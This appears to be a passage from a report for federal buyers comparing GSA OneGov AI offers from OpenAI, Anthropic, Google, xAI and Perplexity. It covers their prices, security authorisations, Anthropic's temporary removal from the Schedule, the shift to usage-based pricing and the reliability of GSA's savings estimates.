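| Perplexity | November 2025 | $0.25 per agency | Not listed; offer closes 31 March 2027 | Perplexity Enterprise Pro for Government | Federal agencies | None |

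While all five offers were open, an agency could have bought all of them for $3.14. The prices differed by at most 75 cents, less than the cost of the staff time needed to compare them, so a buyer has to choose on grounds other than price.

Two more suppliers offered AI at no charge. Microsoft gave agencies a free first year of its Copilot assistant, within a 36-month agreement that also discounts its office software and Azure cloud. GSA's September 2025 arrangement with Meta covers Llama, a family of models that anyone can already download free. Agencies don't need to buy a licence to use Llama, but they do need computers to run it and staff who know how.

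### One dollar per agency or per user?

Sources give different prices for Anthropic's offer. GSA (2025) announced it as $1 per agency, and FedScoop still described it that way in early 2026. By August 2026, GSA's listing gave the price as $1 per user. An agency buying access for 5,000 staff would pay $1 in total at the first price and $5,000 at the second.

Anthropic and GSA probably changed the terms between those dates. The closing date also moved, from August to 30 September, and a typing error is unlikely to have changed both the price and the date. But GSA doesn't appear to have announced a new price. Press reports of "$1 per user" don't settle the matter, because at least one, Will's *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (2026), relied on the same website. An agency that ordered Claude under the first offer should go by the price in its own order.

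### Differences that matter more than price

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were mainly selling an assistant and the models behind it. An employee types a question or uploads a file, and the assistant answers. Google's package also lets staff search their agency's own systems and build agents. The search helps an office whose records are scattered across several systems.

Perplexity's product is somewhere between the two. It searches the web and cites its sources, and agencies can connect it to their own systems. It also runs models from several companies, so an agency could change models without changing supplier.

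xAI's offer includes a "forward-deployed engineering team", meaning engineers who help the customer install the product and fit it into existing work. Since connecting old systems costs far more than any of these subscriptions, a few weeks of an engineer's time could be the most valuable item in the table. GSA's listing doesn't specify how much time an agency gets, so a buyer should ask.

An agency's existing cloud contracts may matter more than the choice of model. FedScoop pointed out in August 2025 that Google already had a large federal cloud business, while OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI generally reached agencies through partners. An agency that keeps its files in Google Cloud can search them with Gemini without moving them to another company's servers. An agency that uses Microsoft's cloud has a reason to consider Copilot first. Microsoft offers the same 20% discount on cloud services as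 Google. It also waives its charges for moving data out, while Google's August listing halved only some of its own. Amazon offers agencies a combined total of up to $1 billion in cloud credits until the end of 2028.

Anthropic's first offer was more clearly open to Congress and the courts than Google's, because it named all three branches of government. GSA labels the Gemini offer "Federal Agencies Only", but it gave Anthropic's the same label, so the label alone doesn't exclude a congressional office or a court. Either should ask GSA whether it is eligible before ordering Gemini.

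By early 2026, ChatGPT Enterprise, Perplexity and Gemini for Government all had FedRAMP Low authorisation. According to Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026), Claude for Government became generally available on 30 September 2026 with High authorisation. An office with sensitive records could therefore consider it without building the restricted cloud folder that Google requires for its High configuration. Moderate authorisation was still pending for Claude Enterprise, the company's commercial edition.

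Agencies can also use Claude through Google's and Amazon's clouds, where Anthropic reports that it also has High authorisation. Choosing Google as a cloud supplier therefore doesn't commit an agency to Gemini models.

### Trying the models on USAi

USAi, GSA's service for testing models before buying, was free at first. An office could take ten records requests it had already answered, give each model the released documents and ask for a timeline of each case. Staff who know the cases would quickly spot a missing inspection or an invented date.

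GSA began charging a "platform fee plus passthrough usage costs" for USAi at the start of September 2026, according to *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* (Will, 2026). GSA didn't answer Will's request for details of the fee. A trial on USAi could now easily cost more than Gemini's 47 cents, so ordering Gemini looks like the cheaper test.

Ryan Palmer, who leads AI architecture at GSA, argues that the main saving is time. *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?* (Bracken, 2026) reports his argument that GSA does the "boring work" of buying and testing, so agencies can avoid spending months on their own "authority to operate", the official permission to run a system. This is a strong argument for an agency that has approved none of the products, since the wait would otherwise use up part of its promotional year.

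USAi is better for comparing models than for judging Google's whole package. An agency couldn't learn from a good answer on USAi whether Gemini's search can find documents in the agency's old file system, or whether its staff could maintain the agents they build. It would need a small trial of Gemini for Government to find that out.

### Anthropic's month off the Schedule

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology during a dispute between the company and the Pentagon. GSA removed Anthropic from USAi and the Multiple Award Schedule the same day. GSA's Josh Gruenbaum announced the end of Anthropic's OneGov deal for all three branches of government, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump directs government to ‘immediately cease’ using Anthropic technology* (2026).

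Some agencies were already using Claude. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) listed a pilot at the Office of Personnel Management and lab-wide access at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which has nearly 10,000 scientists and researchers. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had used Claude to help plan a drive on Mars.

A federal court paused the president's directive on 26 March, and GSA then restored Anthropic to its earlier position (GSA, 2026). In August a judge ruled that the administration had unconstitutionally punished the company for protected speech (CBS News, *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*). Anthropic was still in litigation with the Pentagon in late October.

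Agencies had been without the GSA route to Claude for about a month, for reasons unrelated to its price or performance, and a discount does not protect against such a loss. An agency that relies on any one of these companies should know how it would keep working if the product suddenly became unavailable.

### OpenAI and Anthropic start charging by use

When OpenAI announced its $1 offer, it told agencies that after a year they would have to buy ChatGPT Enterprise or lose access. Anthropic promised only to work with the government on a price that balanced "accessibility with affordability". Both companies replaced their nominal prices in the autumn of 2026.

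OpenAI's new agreement took effect on 1 October 2026 and lasts 27 months. GSA describes it as a 50% discount on usage, which is measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Agencies pay no platform fee and have no minimum order. OpenAI also waived its $15 monthly fee per user, according to *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026). For 5,000 users, that fee would have come to $900,000 a year, on top of usage charges.

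Anthropic extended its $1 offer to 31 October, then on 27 October announced a 40% discount on Claude Enterprise, Claude for Government and the service developers use to build Claude into their own software. Agencies again don't have to spend a minimum amount. OpenAI's and Anthropic's new agreements cover state, local and tribal governments, which can't use Google's 47-cent offer.

The two discount percentages don't show which company is cheaper, because models have different full prices and use different numbers of tokens for the same work. If a hypothetical task cost 10 cents at OpenAI's full price and 8 cents at Anthropic's, the discounted prices would be 5 cents and 4.8 cents. To compare actual costs, an agency would need to run its own tasks on each model and compare the bills.

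Charging by use also makes the total cost harder to predict. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) cited a warning from the research firm Gartner that vendors don't make clear how they count and bill tokens. Tracy Woo, an analyst at Forrester, wrote that "a small group of power users" can account for a disproportionate share of the cost. The Antideficiency Act generally bars federal agencies from spending more than Congress has provided, so an agency needs a firm spending limit before staff start using the product.

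The per-user price that Carahsoft requires at renewal is easier to predict than usage-based pricing, but an agency also pays it for people who rarely log in. Usage-based pricing would probably suit 5,000 employees who each ask a few questions a week. A small team that runs agents all day might do better with a fixed subscription, if its quota is large enough.

### Google keeps the flat price

Google has twice extended its Gemini for Government offer at the same price of 47 cents. One guess is that it needs more time to agree on new terms with GSA. Another is that it sees an advantage in staying nearly free while its two main rivals charge for every question.

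GSA has made it fairly clear that it prefers usage-based pricing. Laura Stanton, then acting head of its contracting arm, called it "the next logical step" and invited other AI companies to make similar deals. A future Gemini offer could well follow the same model as OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

xAI and Perplexity also still had flat prices in GSA's August 2026 listing, and neither appears to have announced what will follow. Their offers close on 14 March and 31 March 2027. With Google's ending on 28 February, all three could disappear within about a month.

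xAI's 18 months need particular care. Counting back from 14 March 2027 gives mid-September 2025, close to when GSA announced the deal. The 18 months therefore probably measure how long the offer runs for everyone, and an agency that joined in February 2027 might get only a few weeks of Grok. Google's listing promises 12 months of service, so a late order for Gemini is probably the better deal, despite costing five cents more.

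### Who is using Gemini?

Neither GSA nor Google has published a count of agencies that ordered Gemini for 47 cents. Khalsa wrote in August 2026 that "numerous agencies" had taken the promotion, but named none as buyers. Agencies generally don't have to report purchases below the micro-purchase threshold to the government's contract database, so a 47-cent order can leave no public record.

The figures for rival products are also hard to compare, because OpenAI counted people with access while Anthropic counted organisations. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that more than a million government employees had access to ChatGPT under its existing agreements. Anthropic reported in October that about 500 federal, state and local organisations used Claude, and that use across federal civilian agencies had grown about twentyfold in a year, but it gave no starting number. None of these figures shows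 how often a typical employee uses the product.

A department that adopts one supplier's AI can still use others, as the Department of Health and Human Services has done. It was the first department to take OpenAI's $1 offer, it gave Anthropic a contract without competition, and Google named it as a user of the separate Gemini for government services. Large departments can afford several suppliers, at least while prices stay low.

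The Defense Department has by far the largest known deployment of Gemini for Government. Khalsa wrote that the department chose it as the first product on GenAI.mil, an internal AI service for three million military and civilian staff. Nextgov/FCW put the service at almost 1.7 million users in July 2026. Some of them may have used other companies' models there.

The Pentagon more likely got Gemini for GenAI.mil through a separate contract than through the 47-cent offer. Khalsa mentions GenAI.mil in a post promoting the offer, which could suggest otherwise, but he doesn't identify the contract, and no public document seems to settle the question. In July 2025, a month before the OneGov deal, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each received a defence contract worth up to $200 million, according to Nextgov/FCW. The Pentagon office that awarded those contracts also chose Gemini for GenAI.mil.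 The 1.7 million users are good evidence that Gemini for Government can serve a very large organisation, but they probably don't show demand for GSA's offer.

### How much has OneGov saved?

GSA's estimate of the savings has grown quickly. In April 2026, GSA's *OneGov Saves Taxpayers $1.1 Billion in First Year* gave that total for all the programme's deals. By August the estimate was about $1.62 billion, including about $1.4 billion from AI discounts, according to Washington Technology. In September GSA raised the total to $1.68 billion and left the AI share unchanged.

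None of these announcements explains the calculation. GSA wrote in September that the AI agreements had expanded access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees, and $1.4 billion divided by 3.5 million is $400 per employee. A year of Gemini Enterprise at its launch price would cost $360. The similarity suggests that GSA multiplied something like a commercial subscription price by the number of people with access, although it could have reached the total another way.

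The 3.5 million figure also needs explaining, because the federal civilian workforce is well under three million even with the Postal Service. GSA must have included the military or counted some people more than once. If it included everyone with access to GenAI.mil, much of the claimed saving would come from a service that the Pentagon probably bought separately.

A calculation based on list prices can greatly overstate what an agency saved. Suppose an agency gives 5,000 people Gemini accounts for 47 cents. At the launch price of $30 per user a month, it would appear to save almost $1.8 million in a year. But if it had planned to buy only 200 accounts for a pilot, it would have spent $72,000, so it saved at most that much. If it had planned to buy none, it saved nothing. In either case, the extra accounts may still have been useful.

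The total could also be too low if, as Birgit Smeltzer suggested, agencies used OneGov prices as leverage in other negotiations. Washington Technology reported that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services negotiated technology discounts beyond OneGov. GSA may well have missed such savings, but they would have to be very large to make up for counting millions of subscriptions that agencies might never have bought.

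Savings figures from the new usage discounts will be even easier to misread, because they rise with spending. Anthropic estimates that its 40% discount will save the government $1 billion. To save that much, the government would have to buy Claude usage worth $2.5 billion at full price, for which it would pay Anthropic $1.5 billion.
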